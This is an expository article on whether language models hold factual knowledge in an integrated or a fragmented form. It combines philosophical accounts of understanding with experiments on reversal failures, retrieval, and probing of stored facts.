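# Fragmented and Integrated Factual Knowledge in Language Models

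## What does it mean for a language model's knowledge to be connected?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models can state many facts about history, science or film without looking anything up, and researchers want to know in what form they hold those facts. The facts might be *integrated*, so that a model can recall each one from different starting points, combine it with others and use it to update others. Or they might be *fragmented*, so that a model states a fact in reply to one question but fails on another that needs the same information.

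The answer matters to anyone who asks a model for information in a form that its training text never used. It is also relevant to whether a model can understand a subject, because many philosophers hold that understanding a subject involves grasping how its parts relate to each other.

### Training, weights and context

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between two units carries a number, its *weight*, and the weights determine what output the network gives for any input. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the task that gives these systems their name. At each point in a text, the network estimates the probability of every possible next token, given the tokens before it:

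P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The network reads the first six words and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this step over a collection that often runs to trillions of words. The sentence leaves a small change across many weights, not a record that someone could later look up.

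This first phase, pretraining, yields a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Experimenters also use fine-tuning to put new facts into a model and study what happens to them. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used Daphne Barrington as one of its fictitious celebrities. No earlier text pairs her with her film, so a model that can name the film must have learned it in the experiment.

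A model can also get a fact from its *prompt*, the text that a user gives it. Reading a prompt does not change the model's weights. A mechanism called attention relates tokens in the text to one another, so two names in the same prompt can affect each other directly. *Knowledge in context* is information in the text that the model is currently reading. *Stored knowledge* is what the model can state from its weights when the prompt contains no relevant information.

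A model may use a fact well when it is in the prompt but badly when it must be recalled from training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used the set of sentences that includes the Barrington example. With the sentences in the prompt, a model could almost always match a description to its name, but after ordinary fine-tuning on them, it almost never could. The failure therefore seems to come from what training stores in the weights or how the model retrieves it, since the model can probably recognize that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent.

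A *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, moves stored knowledge into context. Once the model has written that Barrington directed the film, its later steps can use that sentence as if a user had supplied it. This helps with problems that take several steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that it also brings out answers to simple one-fact questions that the model would otherwise almost never produce. However, a false statement in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely. Anyone interpreting a test result needs to know whether the model could write out its reasoning first.

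### A body of facts as a graph

Researchers often write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (France, capital, Paris). Facts that share a person, place or thing can be joined into a graph, with these entities as points and the relations as arrows. All five facts in the graph below are fictitious, and the arrow from Barrington to the film comes from Berglund and colleagues.

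```
 Ines Barrington                        Tomas Verrill
        ^                                     ^
        | sister                              | composer
Daphne Barrington --director of--> A Journey Through Time


|


| studio


v
                                      Corvane Pictures --home city--> Bergen
```

A model that held these five facts as a connected whole should manage four things.

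- It should recall a fact from either end. "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" use the same arrow, once forwards and once backwards.
- It should combine one fact with another. "Who composed the music for Daphne Barrington's film?" needs two arrows, and the question does not name the film that joins them.
- It should revise whatever depends on a changed fact and leave the rest alone. Suppose it turns out that Ines directed the film. The director's sister is now Daphne, and Verrill has worked with Ines. The studio is still Corvane Pictures and its home is still Bergen.
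- It should give the same answer under any wording. "Whose film is *A Journey Through Time*?" has the same answer as "Who directed it?", and so does the question in Norwegian.

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts in this form. The same stored arrow can be used to answer the forward question, the backward question and any question whose longer path includes it, so a correction to the arrow applies to all of them. A language model has no such list of arrows.

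Information can be well organized for one purpose and still be hard to access for another. A printed telephone directory contains the owner of every listed number, but its alphabetical order helps only a reader who starts from the name. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo illustrate this by asking whether any English word ends in "mt". People who know how to spell "dreamt" may still need a moment to find it, because the spelling is in their memory but not accessible for that purpose.

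The four abilities are hard to test because a right answer is evidence of connection only if the training text did not supply that answer. If the text also contained "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington", a model might answer in both directions from two sentences that it learned separately. If some article mentioned Barrington and Verrill together, the model might answer "Tomas Verrill" only because it associates the two names. Experimenters can control what the training text includes about fictitious facts, but they usually have to guess what it includes about real ones.

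### Three senses of integration

People who call a model's knowledge integrated may be referring to any of three properties, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

*Consistency* means that the model's answers about the film agree with one another across directions, wordings and related questions. *Availability for inference* means that the model can use a fact as a premise to work out something it was not told, without a reminder in the prompt. *Shared representation* means that the model uses the same internal state or component whenever the fact matters.

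Consistent answers do not require a shared representation. A table could have one row for every possible question about Barrington, with the correct reply in each. The answers would be consistent, but correcting one row would leave the others unchanged. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar hypothetical machine, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", which converses by looking up replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. They note that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they produce new text and have a limited capacity to memorise. Still, the example shows that we cannot tell from a model's answers alone how its knowledge is organised internally.

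Real networks can differ in this way too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed from. The researchers trained another by the standard method to reproduce the same picture, a skull. The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal workings differed radically. The researchers found that the trained network had a *fractured* representation, their term for one in which separate pieces do a job that one piece could do.

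Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a similar contrast between two networks that produced a picture of a butterfly. They trained one in the usual way and the other with an added pressure towards regular internal patterns. The pictures were nearly identical, but the second network's internal patterns followed the butterfly's structure much more closely.

The experiments establish that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still be built quite differently inside. These networks store no facts, however, and the claim that large language models are fractured in the same way remains a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues argue that such a difference in structure would affect later learning. If a network had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, improving the first would not improve the second. The same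 reasoning applies to the director of a film. A model that stored two separate copies of the fact could answer both questions correctly, then contradict itself after a correction that changed only one copy.

An experiment by Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, comes closer to factual knowledge. They trained very small language models from scratch on synthetic statements about where and when people were born and died, written in two artificial languages. Many of the facts appeared in only one language. Every model recalled these facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, so a test in that language alone could not have distinguished the models. In the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that did well had developed similar internal states for the same fact in both languages, while those that did badly had separate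 internal states for each language.

Availability for inference is also a separate property. The table of ready-made replies lacks it, because the table contains the answer to who composed the music for Barrington's film only if somebody wrote a row for that question. A model might also use a fact correctly as a step in written reasoning but answer incorrectly when the plain question is worded unusually. The fact would then be available for inference but not perfectly consistent.

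### What one wrong answer can mean

Suppose a model trained on the five facts names the wrong person when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. The error may also come from the test, for instance because the question was ambiguous or the required answer format interfered.

Cognitive scientists address this problem by distinguishing competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics is competent but performs badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)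 applies the point to language models, stating that a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to retrieve. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having *encoded* a fact if it can supply the missing item in at least one prompt that reproduces the original passage up to that point. It counts as *knowing* the fact only if it correctly answers all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction, with different phrasings. An answer to a prompt or question counts as correct if the model is right in more than half of its gradable attempts.

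By this measure, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still did not know 26–34% of them when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% even with written reasoning. A fact that is encoded but not known in this sense is close to being fragmented, since the model can produce it in one setting but not in others. A long passage might let a model guess, but Calderon and colleagues made this less likely by choosing items that are hard to guess and not allowing written reasoning in the encoding test.

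A much smaller hint can be enough to correct an error. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the correct answer. Among answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving a random token instead made the results worse. The first token contains information about the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had the fact. But the models could also reach most of the corrected answers without a hint, through their own written reasoning.

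Other researchers look for the missing answer inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This result shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but to show that the model uses it, researchers would have to alter that activity and observe the effect on the output.

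The format of a test can also hide knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Hu and Frank compared two ways to find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar. The first is to ask the model which of two sentences is better English, and the second is to check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Checking probabilities often gave better results, because answering the question requires an additional skill.

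Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an extreme case. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It always answered "yes", so it was right exactly half the time. But it leaned more strongly towards "yes" when the conclusion did follow. The lean was never weak enough to produce a "no", and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. Villuri and colleagues call this knowledge *miscalibrated*. They distinguish it from *concealed* knowledge, which a probe can find but the output probabilities do not reflect, and from cases where neither the probe nor the probabilities reveal anything. They tested logic rather than the recall of facts, so their result doesn't show how many factual errors have the same cause.

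## What do philosophers require of someone who understands a subject?

Whether a wrong answer counts against someone's understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word for several achievements. In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) compares three statements about a woman called Mary. If she understands that her class starts in an hour, she does little more than know it. If she understands why some coffee spilled, she grasps what made it spill rather than stay in the cup. If she understands the New York City subway, she has what philosophers call *objectual understanding*, the understanding of a whole subject or system, such as chemistry or the French Revolution.

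A person can know a lot about a subject without understanding it. In Grimm's example, Paul knows many facts about Congress but doesn't really know Congress, because he doesn't grasp how its parts affect each other. Philosophers disagree about what exactly Paul is missing.

### Seeing how things fit together

Jonathan Kvanvig gave an early and influential answer in his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*. He requires a grasp of "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships in a large and comprehensive body of information", in a passage that Khalifa quotes in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*. Beliefs cohere when they support or explain one another. A student who has memorised the dates of the French Revolution understands it only if they also see connections between the events, for example that the crown's debts led the king to summon the Estates-General.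 Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply accounts of this kind to AI in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They report that Kvanvig's later work (2018) keeps to this view and refers to explanatory and conceptual links between items of information.

Wayne Riggs, also writing in 2003, held that to understand something, one must somehow see how things "fit together" and admitted that this was fairly uninformative. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, quotes the admission and tries to replace the metaphor with an ability. Someone who moves one part of a simple lever system can see which other parts move with it. Similarly, grasping a system in thought means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others, if at all.

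Suppose a woman's knee knocks her table and her coffee spills. Someone who hears about the knock from a reliable witness knows the cause, but might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm thinks that someone who understands why the coffee spilled can answer such questions.

Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) argues that scientists accept a theory as a whole. A scientist accepts the claims in the kinetic theory of gases because the theory is acceptable overall, not the theory because she has already accepted each claim. She therefore accepts or rejects the claims together. Elgin calls the parts of such a theory *commitments* because they include more than statements of fact. In *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, an interview with 3:16 AM, she also counts as commitments the categories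 that chemists use and the statistical standards they apply to evidence.

According to Elgin (2018), in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, a person who understands a topic endorses, on reflection, an interconnected network of commitments about it. The network must be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and allow non-trivial inferences. It must also be in *reflective equilibrium*, which means roughly that the commitments support one another and that no available alternative is more reasonable. The person must also be able to use the network. De Regt (2018), in a review of Elgin's *True Enough*, stresses that she treats understanding as a kind of know-how.

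Elgin argues that understanding requires more than coherence, since the parts of a well-made conspiracy theory can also support one another. Khalifa goes further and argues that coherence is only a surface feature of understanding. Khalifa grants that, other things being equal, a person who grasps more connections understands better, but only because that person's beliefs are closer to scientific knowledge. Scientists reach this knowledge by considering rival explanations, comparing them against evidence and believing the one the evidence best supports.

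Khalifa's example is the discovery that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis. They then asked the patients about travel, diet and drugs to rule out other causes, and had a second pathologist grade 40 of the samples without knowing the first results. Work like this connects many beliefs, but Khalifa values it because it makes the conclusion hard to get wrong. If Khalifa is right, connections usually accompany understanding but are not its core, so tests of connection would still be informative.

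### Connections between beliefs and connections between things

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, describes a case very close to fragmented knowledge. A person knows four things: a sample turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, acids and only acids do this, the sample is acidic, and the paper turned red because the sample is acidic. We would normally say this person understands the event fairly well. But suppose the person learned each fact from a different informant in a different language, and has not yet translated them into a single language. The person still knows all four facts, but understands little or nothing.

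The person's beliefs do not rest on one another. The belief that the sample is acidic should rest on the colour change together with the rule about acids, but here it rests only on what an informant said. Kelp argues that more facts would not help, even facts about how the others are related, because the person could hold those in isolation too. For Kelp, knowledge is *well connected* to the extent that a person's beliefs rest on each other in ways that match the explanations and supporting reasons the person knows about. Maximal understanding is complete knowledge of a phenomenon, connected as well as possible.

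Grimm holds that understanding is an ability, and Kelp disagrees. Kelp imagines an omniscient being that cannot draw inferences or make predictions, and doesn't need to because it already knows the results. On Kelp's view, this being would understand everything as long as its knowledge was well connected. Kelp also imagines a storyteller who invents a detailed history in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants on the ocean floor. The storyteller can rearrange the story at will and draw conclusions from it, but has learned nothing about elephants. A test of inference therefore measures understanding itself on Grimm's view, but on Kelp's view it measures an ability that understanding normally makes possible.

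In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén argues that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a good enough model of what it depends on and what depends on it. A simple example is a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a missing arrow means that one thing does not affect another. Dellsén also includes dependence relations that may not be causal, such as the way Socrates's death made Xanthippe a widow. A person can improve such a model without learning an explanation of anything, for instance by finding out that two things are unrelated.

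Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept the central idea but argue that Dellsén's version does not ensure that the dependencies a person grasps are properly related to the scientific models in use. They also say it overlooks the fact that scientists who understand a subject are often aware of their models' limits.

### Degrees, gaps and errors

Kelp and Dellsén treat understanding as a matter of degree. Kelp measures it by closeness to the ideal of complete, well-connected knowledge, and Dellsén by how accurate and comprehensive a person's model is. *Explicating objectual understanding* uses three scales: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person's commitment to it is. Kvanvig's phrase "large and comprehensive" doesn't specify an exact size, and Riggs offers no measure.

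In all three graded accounts, context determines how much understanding is enough for us to say simply that someone "understands". Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because of the Sun's gravity. A schoolteacher may credit the child with understanding, but participants in an astrophysics seminar would not.

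A person can therefore understand a subject despite gaps in what they know, though usually to a lesser degree. Dellsén counts only gaps that matter in the context. For example, not knowing how many grains of sand lie on an island in the Maldives lessens hardly anyone's understanding of the 2016 US presidential election.

The accounts differ more sharply on errors. Kelp's is the strictest. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a false belief brings a person no closer to the ideal. Kvanvig allows mistakes about a subject's peripheral claims but not its central ones. For Dellsén, an inaccuracy can be acceptable if it lets a person's model of the subject cover more. Elgin is the most permissive and holds that some falsehoods can be a permanent part of understanding. For example, no gas fits the ideal gas model exactly, but the model highlights important features of real gases by leaving out details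 that make no difference to the inquiry.

Grimm distinguishes *subjective* from *objective* understanding. A shaman who believes, on good but misleading evidence, that he tipped a cup by willing it to tip has subjective understanding. His story fits everything else he believes, and he can say what would have happened had he not willed it. Objective understanding also requires the story to be more or less correct. An internally consistent set of answers is therefore evidence only of subjective understanding until someone checks the answers against the world.

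Kvanvig also holds that a person can understand a subject through luck. Suppose a joker who has done no research writes a history of Comanche dominance on the southern plains, and every statement in it happens to be true. Kvanvig holds that a careful reader could understand the subject from this book without knowing the facts in it, since knowledge excludes such luck. Duncan Pritchard, whose reply Grimm describes, denies that invented claims can give anyone real understanding, even when they turn out to be true.

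### Having a belief at all

Two older theses are about thought in general. Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a belief has its content only within a pattern of other beliefs. One of his examples is a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak tree. For the dog to believe that the cat is in the tree, Davidson argues, it must also have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He gives no fixed list, so a believer may lack any one of these beliefs. But the more of them are missing or false, the less reason there is to say that the belief is about trees.

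Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to this kind of holism on the grounds that two people could hardly ever share a belief if the content of each belief depended on all the others. A moderate version avoids this problem because it requires only that a person have enough related beliefs. On that version, Davidson's thesis sets a condition for having beliefs about a subject, which a person could meet while understanding the subject poorly.

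Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint* in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, at least where the combination makes sense. Evans's reason is that thoughts have parts. Thinking that Daphne Barrington is a director uses an ability to think about Barrington and an ability to think about being a director. Someone who can think this, and can also think that Tomas Verrill is a composer, can recombine these abilities to think that Verrill is a director. A person who has only memorized one sentence in a foreign language cannot recombine its words in this way.

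The constraint concerns which thoughts someone can *entertain*, whether or not the thoughts are true or the person believes them. It does not require anyone to recall a fact. A filmgoer who has forgotten who directed *A Journey Through Time* can still wonder whether Verrill did. Likewise, a model that fails to name the director has not necessarily breached the constraint. Lampinen and colleagues' model did well when the same sentences were in its prompt, so it could apparently process the combination that it failed to retrieve. Better evidence of a breach would be a model that can process "Barrington directed the film" and "Verrill composed the music" but not "Verrill directed the film". For example, it might be unable to conclude that the director and the composer would then be the same person.

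### Five conditions that a test can check

The table shows how far these philosophers' accounts, which were not written as tests for language models, support five conditions that researchers can test. Four are abilities that would come with a connected grasp of the film facts: combination, revision of consequences, reversal (recall from either end) and stability under rewording. The fifth, structured representation, means that the facts are arranged internally in a way that reflects how they are related.

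| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| Combination | Elgin requires it directly; it is a natural sign of the links that Kvanvig, Riggs and Kelp require |
| Revision of consequences | Grimm requires it directly; Dellsén and Elgin require much of what it takes |
| Structured representation | Kelp and Evans require forms of it; Dellsén requires a model but leaves its format open |
| Reversal | No account states it |
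| Stability under rewording | No account states it |

Revision covers two abilities, and a model could have one without the other. Grimm asks whether a person can anticipate the effects of a hypothetical change. Researchers who edit a fact in a model test whether its other answers actually change. Elgin's account bears more directly on actual change, because a network of claims that responds to evidence cannot keep a claim that has lost its support.

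Structured representation is the hardest condition to establish from correct answers. Kelp requires that beliefs actually be based on one another, which depends on how a mind is organised. Dellsén is less demanding and takes no position on whether people think with map-like models, because a set of statements describing the model would be enough. So a researcher who finds no map inside a language model has not shown that the model fails to meet Dellsén's requirement.

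The requirements of reversal and stability under rewording come from critics of language models. Philosophers writing about people mostly assumed that someone who has a fact can use it in either direction and in different words, and they asked how that fact is related to *other* facts. "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" state a single fact, so failing to get from one to the other is different from failing to see how two facts are connected. Dependence also has a direction, since the spill depended on the knock but not the reverse. Kelp's litmus case comes closest to a condition on wording, but the difficulty there is joining four facts, and the languages only make it easier to see that the facts haven't been joined.

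These two conditions can still matter. Kelp says that a person understands a phenomenon in a given context if they know enough about it to succeed at the tasks required in that context. An archivist who must identify directors from film titles needs to recall the facts in that direction. But failing to recall a celebrity's name from a description is weak evidence about someone's understanding of chemistry, where the important relations are explanatory.

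### The case for a weaker standard

Nobody meets all five conditions perfectly. A historian who understands the French Revolution may forget the year of a decree, give incompatible figures in two lectures, and overlook a consequence of her own theory until a student points it out. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on axioms that led to a contradiction, and learned of it only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Yet he clearly understood logic. Elgin requires an acceptable body of commitments to be consistent, but this is a standard to work towards. In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin (2025) studies how people and communities correct their mistakes over time.

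Ordinary usage also favours a lower standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle reserved *episteme*, their nearest term for understanding, for an exceptionally high achievement, whereas people now readily apply "understanding" to much more modest ones. Kelp thinks that many philosophers set the standard too high because they begin by looking for a minimum threshold. Kelp instead starts from ideal understanding and measures how far someone is from it, so a small child who answers some easy multiple-choice questions can count as understanding the topic in a suitable context. A dyslexic student who cannot perform the usual tasks can also count, if the student knows enough to succeed when given the necessary skills and good conditions.

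A standard this flexible would let almost anyone qualify in a context where the tasks are easy enough. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) observe in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a person's abilities to explain, predict and reason about a subject usually occur together. This is why we treat one failure as some evidence against the person's understanding, and why we can excuse it when the person does well at everything else. Whether the same inferences hold for a language model, whose understanding Freeborn (2026) describes as fractured, depends on how its failures are distributed. An occasional slip that a reminder corrects is compatible with understanding on any of the graded accounts, but a failure that recurs whenever a question requires joining two facts is much closer to Kelp's litmus case.

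## What happens when a model is asked for a learned fact in reverse?

Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" A language model trained on the fact only in this order can usually answer only the first question. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. A *reversal failure* occurs when a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question about B with A.

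Swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always preserve its meaning. "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not imply that every director is Daphne Barrington. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more exactly. If the training text states that A has relation R to B, a fair reverse question starts from B and uses the inverse relation, R⁻¹. For example, the inverse of "directed" is "was directed by".

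### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, paired them at random, and sorted the resulting facts into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

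The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on all 3,600 sentences. They then asked about the first two groups in wordings that the training text had not used. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

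The 50.0% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Exact matching could also explain the 0.1%, since the reverse question there asks for a description. It doesn't explain the 0.0%, because the answer there is a name, and a random guess among the 30 names would be right about 3% of the time.

A model might still have learned something in the reverse direction without learning enough to give the right answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared two probabilities:

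P(correct name | description) and P(random name | description)

If training had created even a weak link from description to name, then given the description, the correct name should be more probable on average than a random one. A comparison across 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, showed no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the 12, the random name was on average slightly more probable than the correct one.

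Lampinen and colleagues found a bias that could help hide such a link. When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the fine-tuned model always favored names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. Barrington's name had only come at the beginning. A weak association between her and her film could therefore exist but be hidden by a strong bias toward ending sentences with other names.

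To help the models generalise, Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, switched to Meta's Llama-1 models and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 sentences, but accuracy in reverse stayed close to zero. They concede that a model learns to predict what people write, so it could in principle have drawn the right conclusion without stating it. But people who write that A is B often also write that B is A, so a good learner would pick up this pattern and expect the second statement after reading the first.

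They found the same failure with instructions, so it is not limited to names and descriptions. The training text told Llama-1 models how to answer 1,100 questions, and for 1,000 of these it also demonstrated the question followed by its answer. Some models read instructions that gave the question first (answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"). Others read instructions that gave the answer first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see that question). On the 100 questions without a demonstration, models in the first group were right more than 80% of the time and models in the second less than 7%. The second group's few correct answers were probably chance, because an answer learned for one question sometimes suits another.

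### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues looked for the failure in real knowledge by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

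The gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. A model that could use each fact both ways would have scored close to 100% on those pairs.

Berglund and colleagues nevertheless call this evidence tentative, because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspect that few texts mention the parent before the celebrity, but they could not confirm that the data gave a particular fact in only one order. Pfeiffer's name is also much rarer than her son's, which might make it a poor cue whatever order the training texts used. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but this is less likely because Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

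### Models trained from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies they had written of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the models learned these facts without fine-tuning, the results don't depend on whether fine-tuned facts are unusually rigid.

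Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models fail only because they are unused to backward questions. They trained their models to answer such questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was near zero on all ten kinds of question, including the easiest, which gave all six details and asked only for a first name. It stayed near zero when the biographies appeared in five different wordings with the sentences shuffled, although models trained on text this varied answered forward questions with over 96% accuracy. Using bigger models with a dataset 50 times as large also made no difference.

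Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the name. The questions then followed the order of the training text, so the models no longer had to recall facts in reverse.

Models can fail to reverse a fact even when they understand what the relation in it means. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the meaning of a relation separately from word order by training small models from scratch on invented families. For the people in the test, the training text included "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". Under the best training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, so they must have learned from the other families that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". But in this question A still comes first and B is the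 answer, the same order as in the training sentence. When the question started from B and the answer was A, accuracy dropped sharply.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4's memory of books. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. People would also struggle to recall the preceding sentence, and GPT-4's training data are again unknown. With Bible verses, GPT-4 could work around the problem by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the text they label, so no step required recall in reverse.

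### Facts in the prompt, and answers to choose from

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt, as it did in the test by Lampinen and colleagues. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence about one of their celebrities and three worked examples, then asked for the fact in the opposite order. Accuracy was 100% in seven of eight tests and 96.67% in the other, and even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, was this accurate. But the model doesn't need to retrieve a fact that is already in the prompt, so we can learn little from this result about how the weights store it.

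Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested a case between these two, in which the prompt contains the possible answers but not the fact. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same celebrities, then asked about each celebrity with an open question and with a choice between four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply, so a wrong answer can still score a few percent.

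| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name, then description | Name (reverse) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description, then name | Description (reverse) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

When the name came first in training, the models could hardly ever produce it from the description, but they often picked it correctly from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models learn that the name and the description belong to the same person but are poor at recalling facts in reverse.

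At least part of this success may have a simpler explanation. Given four names, a model can recall what each person is known for and pick the one that fits, which uses only the trained direction. Lin and colleagues' follow-up supports this account. They asked four of the models to write the most relevant fact before choosing, and for these questions the fact started with a name between 82% and 97% of the time. The multiple-choice scores show that the weights contain the information needed to identify the person, but not that they contain a link from the description back to the name.

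The third row is stranger because these models had learned to go from description to name and did so reliably in open questions, but did no better than chance when shown the same description with four names. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When offered Hawthorne and three other names, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him. The model had certainly stored the fact, but could not access it in the multiple-choice question, even though that format looks easier. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start recall from names, which fails for people whose names never came first in training.

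Lampinen and colleagues describe another exception, in which their models did somewhat better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related information. Suppose a model has learned that birds include eagles and is asked whether eagles are a type of bird. If the training text also says that eagles have wings, the model can use that fact to connect eagles to birds. A correct answer to a reverse question about a well-covered subject may therefore come from other facts that the model learned in the order the question requires.

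### Current models

Models now do only modestly worse when asked for real facts in reverse. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, counting a question as direct if its answer was the item that came later in the Wikipedia passage and as reverse if its answer came earlier. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse, and all but one of the other models also did worse in reverse. Written reasoning helped more with reverse questions than with direct ones, and reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

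When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Lin and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about this inference, since a model can pass such a test by working forwards from each option. Many Wikipedia facts are probably also stated in the opposite order elsewhere on the web, so a model may not have had to reverse them.

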